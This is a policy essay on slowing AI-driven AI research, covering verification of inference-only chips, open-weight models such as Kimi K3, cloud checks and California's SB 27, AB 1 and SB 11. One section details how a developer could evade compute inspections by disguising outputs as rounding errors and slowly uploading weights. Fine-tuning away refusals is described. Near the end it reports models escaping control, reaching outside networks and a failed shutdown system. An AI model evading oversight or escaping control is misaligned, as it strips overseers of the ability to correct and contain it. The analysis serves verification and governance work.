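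New data centers could have such limits from the start. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the research organization RAND, describes facilities divided into sealed compartments, with links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and says that companies can build them with proven technology. RAND designed them to stop foreign governments from stealing models, so they wouldn't by themselves prove that nobody inside was training a model.

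### Training with inspected chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists how computing power is divided between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. But a developer whose inspected chips do only inference can still build better models. Running AI research agents is inference, and so is generating the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, which can take most of the computing power that reinforcement learning uses.

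The essay on slowing AI training describes a developer with 95% of its computing power under inspection and 5% in secret data centers:

1. The inspected chips attempt programming problems, as they might for a customer.
2. The best attempts go to the secret data centers as ordinary text.
3. The secret chips use them to adjust the model's weights.
4. The developer loads the new weights onto the inspected chips and starts again.

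The developer doesn't have to falsify anything in the first round. The declared model produced the outputs, the inspected chips ran only inference, and the taps recorded all the traffic. An inspector would have to ask who the customer was and what it did with the answers.

Later rounds are harder because the inspected chips must run an undeclared model, and re-running its outputs would expose most of them. The essay argues that the developer could still smuggle out the best 1% of attempts by disguising them as rounding errors, because current prototypes of this check tolerate deviations in about 1% of outputs. The developer must also load new weights onto the chips. At 100 kilobytes a second, a three-gigabyte piece of a model takes about eight hours to load, while developers normally update the weights every few minutes during reinforcement learning. The essay argues that a delay of a few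 hours would do little harm to the training.

The 1% step is the weakest part of this scenario. The essay cites research in which reinforcement learning began to work less well when developers kept only one-sixteenth of the attempts, and keeping 1% is about six times stricter. The developer would probably train more slowly than it could openly. But even one round with an approved model could produce a lot of useful training data, and each newly approved model would allow another round.

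According to the essay, any one of three stricter checks would probably make this impractical with current training methods:

- The inspector accounts for more than 95% of the computing power or memory on the inspected machines, leaving little room for secret attempts.
- The inspector has the machines' memory wiped every few minutes, so that an eight-hour upload never finishes.
- Re-running becomes exact enough that fewer than 0.01% of outputs can deviate unnoticed.

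An inspector could confirm that the chips' memory has been wiped by having the chips fill it with random-looking data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces. Only a chip that has stored the data can answer quickly. A one-gigabyte model could be hidden in 0.005% of the combined memory of a hundred 192-gigabyte chips, so the wipe has to cover nearly all of that memory.

When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. A later, more optimistic edit predicted prototypes that would meet some of them within months. The essay guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that get around the stricter checks, but perhaps much less if AI were already speeding up their research.

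Inspectors could also check what the inference is for. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as the share of computing power used for training reveal too little to prevent secret AI development. MIRI's proposed system would instead identify each run of a model and the hardware it ran on, and could check whether the company used only approved models for permitted purposes. Inspectors would then have to decide which work counts as AI research, a problem human auditors also face.

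### How ready the checks are

Ansari's September 2026 review rates twenty controls on a four-point scale, from technology already in commercial use to ideas that nobody has implemented. He based the ratings on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt. A second person independently rated seven of the controls, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

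The fifteen controls with commercial foundations include counting tokens, identifying customers, limiting how many requests each customer can make and filtering answers. Most of the harder technical checks are among the other five.

| Ansari's rating | Controls outside the fifteen |
|---|---|
| Two to three years away | Attestation; classifying workloads by which parts of a model they activate |
| Five to ten years away | Zero-knowledge proofs; a signed certificate for each output |
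| Speculative | Monitoring the power and cost of each request |

Ansari then rates how well each control would work against four kinds of opponent (developers, companies that serve models, users, and people who retrain models) at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty controls are rated adequate against a user with few resources. None is rated adequate against a highly capable state that serves models itself, and only three are rated partly effective: attestation, signed records of an agent's commands, and limits on the number of requests. The main reason is that a state can run a model on its own machines, where no outside provider counts tokens or filters answers. For the same reason, "partly effective" seems generous for limits on requests.

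This finding mostly concerns tools that companies built for cooperative customers. Ansari's list omits re-running outputs and tapping a data center's network, which researchers are designing for inspections where the owner may cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that inspectors could verify what data centers are doing within a few years, if governments make a serious effort to install special hardware and build a facility that both sides trust to re-run work.

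The equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, its progress review found that the algorithms had advanced a lot, but that work to secure the re-running servers, install taps, and arrange physical security and audits was behind schedule. Nobody had yet begun systematic attacks on the re-running method. Lucid, a startup, now operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team will publish its results even when a check fails.

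## Models that run outside their developer's control

Screening, vetted access and halt orders work only if the developer, or a cloud company under contract to it, holds the weights. Once someone else has a copy, the developer can't read logs of its use, cut off users by closing their accounts, or withdraw the model.

The safeguards weaken as well. Safety classifiers are separate programs, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave them out. The model's trained refusals are part of its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change those refusals with further training, known as fine-tuning. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning defeats the safeguards inside a model, but that outside ones, such as a cloud company's checks on its customers, can still work.

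### Published, stolen or copied

Most models outside their developer's control are there because the developer published them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, posted the weights of Kimi K3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on July 27, 2026. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes how a cloud company had the model answering questions on rented chips the next day. Each of the company's four machines downloaded the full 1.56 terabytes in about 32 minutes. Moonshot's license sets extra terms for large commercial services, but those terms won't deter a criminal.

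A thief with an equally fast connection could copy a model of that size in half an hour. At 100 kilobytes a second, the limit proposed for racks in inference-only data centers, the same theft would take about 180 days. Such limits are useful only until the weights are stolen. After that, the developer has no more control over the stolen model than over a published one, and may not know who has it.

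A rival can also copy a model by distillation, which requires only the model's answers to a great many questions. The provider can look for bulk collection and close the accounts, but it can't take back the answers. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the columnist 佘 (2026) describes mounting accusations this autumn by Anthropic, OpenAI and US security agencies against Chinese developers. Moonshot has replied that K3's gains came from its own architecture. 佘 adds that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, still improved after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses.

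Neither point is conclusive, because a company can design an original architecture and still train on a rival's answers, including answers it collected before the defenses improved. But Kimi's launch post attributes K3.1 Pro's progress to much more computing power in post-training, which can improve a model without any distillation. Stopping distillation would probably slow the open developers down, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

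### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day an open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
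|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend. A model's lag also grows every day after its release. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323. Mozilla's estimate is similar, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). European developers also publish large models. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web.

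The gap can be very small on single tests. Kimi reports that K3.1 Pro passed 65.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports a wider gap on Amazon's own coding test, where Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 85%.

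The gap also depends on when it is measured. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in October Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its separate Intelligence Index, three behind Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. By December 4, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Closed developers had released stronger models in the meantime, though Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time.

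Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging several years of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is specific to its era. They note that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for paid work, whereas K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. So a three-month lag matters more now than in early 2025. Raschka's figures also leave out models that companies keep private, and open models are further behind those.

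Even so, K3.1 Pro scores higher on Raschka's index than Fable 5, which the US government forced off the market in June. The index measures general ability, so K3.1 Pro may be worse at hacking. But the government's order, which kept Fable 5 from foreigners for 18 days, could not have kept that level of general ability from them for more than about five months, even if it had stayed in force.

Abilities take longer to reach hardware that an individual can own. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) estimated that models small enough for one high-end gaming card matched the best scores of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay is probably somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks. Such a card has 32 gigabytes of memory, and K3's weights would fill about 49 cards. People who want K3's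 abilities at home therefore have to wait for a smaller model that matches it. Compressing a large model to fit on a small machine works badly. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) describes hobbyists who ran a heavily compressed DeepSeek-V3 on gaming cards, got poor answers, and saw the model crash after a few hundred words.

### From one copy to ten thousand agents

K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so both should need about the same hardware. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (blocks of weights that specialize in different inputs) for each token, but the chips have to hold all of them in memory. One copy needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or 16 B200s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, presumably for a busy service. At the prices 凤凰网 gives, 64 B200s would cost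 25.6 million yuan, so the minimum of 16 would cost 6.4 million, or roughly $900,000. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) adds that 64 top chips would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply.

Renting is much easier. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, so one copy costs:

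8 chips × $10.85 × 24 hours ≈ $2,083 a day

One copy can serve several agents at once. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* replays real coding sessions and finds that a B300 system can handle about nine at once at 57 tokens a second each, or five at 105. The costs below assume that the system has eight chips.

| What runs | Chips | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, with up to nine agents | 8 | $2,083 |
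| 10,000 agents, nine to a copy | About 8,900 | $2.3 million |
| 10,000 faster agents, five to a copy | 16,000 | $4.2 million |
| 10,000 copies with an agent each | 80,000 | $20.8 million |

These prices can change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* used a retail price of $3.00 per chip-hour in the summer. At that price, one copy would cost $576 a day. A company that owns its chips pays even less. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* finds that Nvidia's GB300 racks process tokens for 23% less than B300s do.

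Ten thousand agents could do useful AI research. According to Moonshot's technical report, as described in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), K3 spent 24 hours speeding up four pieces of low-level chip code and matched Claude Fable 5, cutting the running time of one piece by 73.6%. It also wrote its own compiler, a program that translates code into chip instructions. These jobs have clear measures of success, so they provide little evidence about whether K3 can choose good research projects. The table leaves out the many additional chips the agents would need for their experiments.

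### When the cost of inference protects people

For large-scale AI research, the example supports Ord's argument that costly inference makes open or stolen weights less dangerous. Ten thousand agents would cost about $850 million a year, not counting experiments. If each task took a hundred times as much inference, they would cost about $85 billion a year, which no criminal group and few companies could pay.

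A government or a big AI company could afford the cheaper version, and may already own enough chips. Ten thousand agents would also need only a tiny part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like the earlier Kimi K2.6. At 57 tokens a second each, the agents would produce 570,000 tokens a second, or at most about 0.1% of that capacity. K3 is larger, so the agents' true share would be higher, but cost would still be a much bigger obstacle than a worldwide shortage of chips.

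The numbers also support Ord's exception for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks. For about $175,000, a group could rent 96 chips, enough to run 12 copies of a model, and put 100 agents on one problem for a week. Ord cites an estimate that using 100 times as much compute for inference could help as much as using roughly 10 to 100 times as much for pre-training, although the gains level off. The extra inference can make older open models good enough for a dangerous task.

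This applies best to hacking. An attacker can run many attempts and see at once which one works, and a single successful extortion could repay the cost. Repeated attempts help less in biology, where a computer usually can't check which answer is right.

The argument also fails for misuse that needs little inference. At Moonshot's price of $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token scam message costs half a cent. Expensive inference therefore offers real protection against private groups running large automated research projects, some protection against difficult attacks on many targets at once, and little against mass fraud or a single well-funded attack.

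### Cloud companies as a checkpoint

Most people who want eight B300s will rent them, so cloud companies can still learn something about these customers. According to Ansari's summary, Egan and Heim want the US government to require firms that sell computing power for advanced AI development to check who their customers are, much as banks do. Heim and colleagues would have cloud companies secure models and data, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules.

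These proposals fit the large project much better than the small one. A customer who wants 8,900 chips has to negotiate a contract with a provider and pay millions, and the provider can ask what the chips are for. Someone who wants only eight looks like thousands of ordinary business customers. Checking identities might still deter some people and would help the police afterwards, but the provider couldn't tell from the bill or the number of chips whether the model was writing accounting software or breaking into a hospital's computers.

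If the law required extra checks on anyone renting more than 1,000 chips, a customer could avoid them by renting 900 from each of ten companies. Regulators would have to combine the companies' records to notice this, as they do with banks' records when someone splits up a large payment. They would also need rules for firms that rent chips and resell access to them.

Some cloud companies run open models for their customers, and they can see far more of how the models are used than companies that only rent out chips. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. A host like this can put its own classifiers around an open model such as K3, read flagged requests and close accounts. Much of the ordinary use of open models can therefore still be screened, but someone with bad intentions can avoid screening by renting chips and running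 the model themselves.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. The reporting requirement would have applied to training models but not to running them, so a cloud company would not have had to report a foreign customer for running ten thousand agents.

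### Renting and exporting chips

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's old opinions on remote software, which complicated the June order against Anthropic, make these rentals hard to control because the chips never cross the border. In May 2025 the department warned that renting out chips to train a model could require a license if the provider knew the model was for weapons or military intelligence, but this warning, too, was about training rather than running models.

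The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control this kind of access directly. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by June. The Act would mostly affect large customers, for the same reason that other cloud checks do. A provider would also have to find out who controls a customer, since a shell company in Singapore or Malaysia can sign the contract.

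Controls on the chips have loosened. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. 凤凰网 estimates that eight H200s can run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and that 16 can run the larger DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even a strict limit on future sales couldn't stop a Chinese organization from running a few copies on chips it already has. 吕 reports that K3's engineering tests used chips from a supplier other than Nvidia.

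A shortage of computing power limits how many copies of a model a company can run. On July 19, just before releasing K3's weights, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscribers because it was short of computing power, according to a Yicai headline. Chip controls are therefore a reasonable way to limit large-scale inference in another country, but a poor way to keep that country from using a particular model. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help find smuggled chips but would not show what they were running.

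### Model-sharing sites and missing knowledge

Sites such as Hugging Face could test models before posting them, ask downloaders to identify themselves, or remove versions that someone has modified to take out the safeguards. Removal makes it harder for people acting on impulse to find a model, but it doesn't affect existing copies, which users can share directly or post on a site in another country.

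Federal policy has mostly favored publishing model weights. The January 2025 rule on weights, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, exempted those already public. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models and does not make sharing sites responsible for screening them.

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. This should last longer than a trained refusal, because whoever runs the model can't uncover what it never learned. Removal works best for narrow subjects that few honest users need, such as details about particular pathogens. It doesn't work well for hacking, because a model that can find and fix flaws in software has most of what it needs to exploit them. In the United States, developers decide whether to remove such data.

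Someone determined could still teach the model the subject that was removed, or give it documents to read while it works. Either takes expertise and material that many would-be attackers lack. Removing the knowledge is therefore worthwhile, especially as it is one of the few safeguards that remain when someone else runs the weights, but it has to happen before release. Testing does too, because if testers find a problem a week after publication, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

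### The case for publishing weights

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers could only wait, whereas a company running an open model on its own machines could have kept using it. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can raise the price or change the model without warning. Independent safety researchers can study an open model's weights, but they can usually see only a closed model's answers.

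Outsiders also improve models they can inspect. vLLM describes how an independent programmer sped up one of K3's components. The vLLM team tested the changes and built them into its own software within a day. Nvidia and other technology companies signed a public letter in July defending open models. 快刀青衣 points out that chip makers have a commercial interest in free models because they increase demand for hardware, but that interest doesn't make the companies' arguments wrong.

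Many supporters also fear that two or three companies, or the governments that can give them orders, will decide who may use powerful AI. The events of June make this fear credible. Publication spreads that power unevenly, though, because most people can't afford to run K3 themselves. 快刀青衣 expects the main beneficiaries to be cloud companies and large firms that want to keep their data on internal networks.

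The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that publication is permanent. A company that only sells access to a model can add a classifier or withdraw the model if it discovers a new danger, but it can't do either once it has published the weights. Some of the benefits also don't require immediate publication. A six-month delay would leave a hospital with a somewhat worse model for that time, while publishing six months too early may let a criminal do irreversible harm.

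Supporters can answer that one more open model adds little risk when others are about as good. This is a fair argument for a model that trails K3.1 Pro, as Ergo does, but it doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a new level of ability. Supporters can also point out that defenders usually get a head start, because closed models reach that level first. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview on April 7, and the weights of K3.1 Pro came out on November 4. If K3.1 Pro is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which its general scores don't establish, those partners had about seven months to repair their systems, and smaller organizations had much less time.

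One compromise is to sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did for about 12 days with K3.1 Pro. During that time, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. A delay of several months would give outside testers time to look for dangerous abilities and let software makers use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. The public would lose some of the benefits of openness at first but get nearly all of them later. A delay would not be enough for abilities that have no good defense against them, such as serious help with biological weapons. The developer would have to remove those abilities or keep the weights private.

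## California's SB 27 and other bills to limit AI research use

The waiting periods and compute caps described so far are voluntary experiments or proposals. On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would make both compulsory. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor the bill.

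### What SB 27 would require

The main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the last 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

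From April 1, 2027, these companies would have to keep frontier R&D below a set share of their computing power and wait a set time before using a new model for that research. Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill does not yet specify the share or the waiting time. The law's effect will depend largely on those two numbers, since a 90% cap and a one-day wait would change almost nothing.

The April date is ambitious because most California laws take effect the following January at the earliest. To start sooner, a bill normally has to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

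Each month, the companies would publish a "frontier visibility report" on what their best models can do, staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and how the companies divide their computing power. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists the categories of computing use as risk mitigation, R&D and serving customers.

The regulator would be the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. It would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. From July 2027 it could also limit the pace of progress in other ways, or require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that these powers may include absolute limits on how far capabilities can advance.

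The office could use these powers only if it found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to review less burdensome options.

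Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine per violation per day is $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. At 1%, a company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $400 million a day for each violation. If lawmakers chose a tiny percentage, the maximum would be $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation lasting a year, which a company in a close race might be willing to pay. The bill has no criminal penalties.

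### One developer's year

Suppose lawmakers set the cap at 30% and the wait at 60 days, and a developer has a million chips that together perform about 10²⁷ operations a month. Last year it spent $6 billion on computing for frontier research and $1.5 billion on research staff, so the law covers it. Until now it has used 64% of its operations for capability research, roughly the share in Dean and Larsen's example.

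On April 1, 2027, the developer has to cut its research from 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month to 3 × 10²⁶. It is about to start a training run of 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and it always reserves half its research computing for experiments and AI agents. Without the law, the run would have ended in mid-May:

4.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.2 × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.4 months

Under the cap, it lasts until June 30:

4.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.5 × 10²⁶ = 3 months

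The waiting period then begins. The developer can sell the new model in July and use it to search its own systems for security flaws, but its researchers have to keep using the previous model until August 29. Together, the two rules delay the new model's use in AI research by about three and a half months. The company loses less progress than that because its researchers can still work with the old model.

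In October, the emergency office finds that AI research is still speeding up dangerously. It considers and rejects milder measures, then lowers the cap to 20%. But the developer has bought chips all year and now has 1.5 million. Its allowance is 20% of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 3 × 10²⁶, the same as in April. An office that wants to slow research with a percentage cap therefore has to tighten it faster than companies add computing power.

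In November, the developer trains a small model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.6% of a month's operations. The model is below the bill's threshold, so the developer can use it for AI research the same day.

By the end of March 2028, the developer has published a year of monthly reports. No outsider has had to check any of them, because the bill doesn't require independent verification until October 1, 2028.

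### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they also offer the most detailed criticism so far. Their main concern is that the waiting period and the cap cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves out small models like the one in the example. Methods are improving so quickly that a new model below this threshold may soon do the research as well as an older, larger one.

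How much this matters depends on the length of the wait. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 30 billion weights trained on 50 trillion tokens takes:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model of that size fits on a high-end gaming card when compressed, and Epoch AI estimated that the best models for such cards were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. With a 60-day wait, a developer's previous large model would usually still be better at research than the small one, so the exemption would do little harm. With a nine-month wait, the small model could be as good or better. The exemption therefore limits how much lawmakers can gain by lengthening the wait, and that gain shrinks as small models catch up.

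Lifland and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think a new small model can probably already beat the larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. That may be true inside a leading company, because its training methods are better than the ones it publishes.

A developer could also train the small model on answers from its newest large one. The waiting period's ban on using a new model's output applies only to work on frontier models. The bill doesn't count a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model, so the ban may not cover this kind of distillation.

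The threshold also affects which companies count as very large, because only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward the $1 billion. A company with a $5 billion research budget could escape the cap by spending only $900 million of it on models above the threshold.

Thresholds like this usually protect startups and universities, but here the $1 billion test already does that. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it entirely would extend the rules to a large company's small speech-recognition models, which no one is worried about. Lawmakers could instead cover any small model that does AI research about as well as a covered one, though this would require testing small models' research ability.

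Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### Eighteen months without outside checks

The cap would apply for 18 months before anyone outside the company had to verify the figures. Lifland and colleagues note that the emergency office would have no power to audit the companies itself during that time. If a developer misclassified its research and reported that it was under the cap, the office would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers and news reports to find out.

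The timing looks worse given the forecasts of the bill's own supporters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives May 2027 as his median date for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, and his co-authors' medians are later in 2027. If they are right, AI will take over most of the research about a year before the first required check. The whole bill may then also come too late, because April 1 is only a month before Kokotajlo's median date.

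There are practical reasons for a delay. Companies don't yet keep records in a form auditors can use, and few auditors know how to classify thousands of research jobs. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out. But the state could give the emergency office the power from the first day to inspect records, and leave full monthly verification for later. Even a few surprise inspections would make it riskier for companies to file false reports.

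Loose definitions make the lack of checks worse. Each company may choose how to count its operations and may leave out startups' research, so it could report a low figure without lying. An auditor who arrived in October 2028 might have to accept the company's method.

### Supporters and doubters

Supporters mostly accept that the bill has faults but argue that there isn't time to wait for a better one. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe backs both SB 27 and its companion AB 1 because he thinks good bills shouldn't be rejected for being imperfect. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and said he hoped Google would support them. Both are employees giving their own opinions.

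Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger from self-improving AI may be less than a year away, and that this justifies the risk of misapplication. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year. They would use that time for safety research and to seek a lasting slowdown through federal law and international agreements.

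Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who helped present the bill, argues that companies won't slow down alone. He says basic safety practices exist, but companies largely don't follow them because none is willing to fall behind (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A law covering all the leading companies would address that problem better than Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait does.

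The doubts are more about the method than the aim. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because he worries about caps set as a fraction of computing power. The example somewhat supports that worry, since a growing company could cancel out the October cut by buying chips. Amodei also prefers other limits to compute caps.

Mowshowitz expects some people to object that the bills would protect big companies from competition. This is a weak objection to SB 27, which limits the biggest spenders and leaves smaller rivals free. The more serious worry, which he says he would have had a year ago, is that a state emergency office would decide every three months how fast a major industry may do research. A mistake in either direction could do great harm. The required findings and the review of milder options reduce the risk of an arbitrary decision,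 but they also slow down a necessary one.

### AB 1, SB 11 and Congress

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would control which models a company may use rather than how much research it does. It would rewrite SB 53, California's existing AI safety law, to require developers to assess severe dangers, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Mowshowitz says AB 1 would also lower SB 53's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

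AB 1 would also place independent safety auditors inside the companies, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports. Because the state would assign the auditors, they should depend less on a company's goodwill than evaluators the company picks. If both bills passed, the auditors might notice false compute figures well before October 2028.

In an emergency, the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The order would cover models in the developer's own data centers, which the US Commerce Department's June export-control letter could not easily do. It would be only as effective as the company's shutdown system, and OpenAI's failed in September.

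AB 1 is closer than SB 27 to what parts of the industry already accept. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also asks for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Testing before release would miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

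State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 11 goes further than either bill. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium does not require choosing a percentage, but it makes the definition of self-improving AI much more important. A definition limited to systems that design their successors with no human help might not stop anything companies do today, while one that included every use of AI to improve AI would also stop the coding help that engineers have relied on for years.

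Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a federal Human Control Over AI Act. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so any version of Khanna's will have to start again then. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

California looks more likely than Congress to pass such limits. Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have expressed support for new AI rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), though their support is not a promise to sign SB 27. Lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the same day, including one with criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human control, and SB 27 will have to compete with them for attention.

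### What the law already requires inside companies

Existing laws require companies to assess and report some risks of using models internally, but none of the three main laws sets a limit on AI research.

| Law or bill | What it covers | What it requires for internal use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Risk summaries sent to the state | In force since January 1, 2026 |
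| RAISE Act (New York) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | A published safety plan and fast incident reports, with no limit on research | Signed; due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Disputed for models not yet on the market | In force; the European Commission can enforce these duties since August 2026 |
| AB 1 (California) | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment before use; state-assigned evaluators; emergency suspension | Introduced |
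| SB 27 (California) | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP; main limits only for companies spending over $1 billion on frontier R&D | Compute cap, waiting period and monthly reports | Introduced |
| SB 11 (California) | Self-improving AI | Temporary moratorium | Introduced |

The clearest duty is in SB 53, which requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary itself. *SB 53* lets it submit the summary confidentially, so the public may never learn what it contains.

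The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve something specific, such as expert help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading control. Research that becomes too fast for people to follow doesn't fit this definition until it leads to such an incident. AB 1 would close that gap by treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in itself.

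Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Bonta says his office is monitoring compliance with SB 53. In November the office sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to secure its models during testing and had been slow to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face and related incidents. According to Focal News, OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or the models gained access to outside networks.

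New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The shorter deadline matters when a model has escaped its test environment, because a report after two weeks is mostly useful for working out what went wrong.

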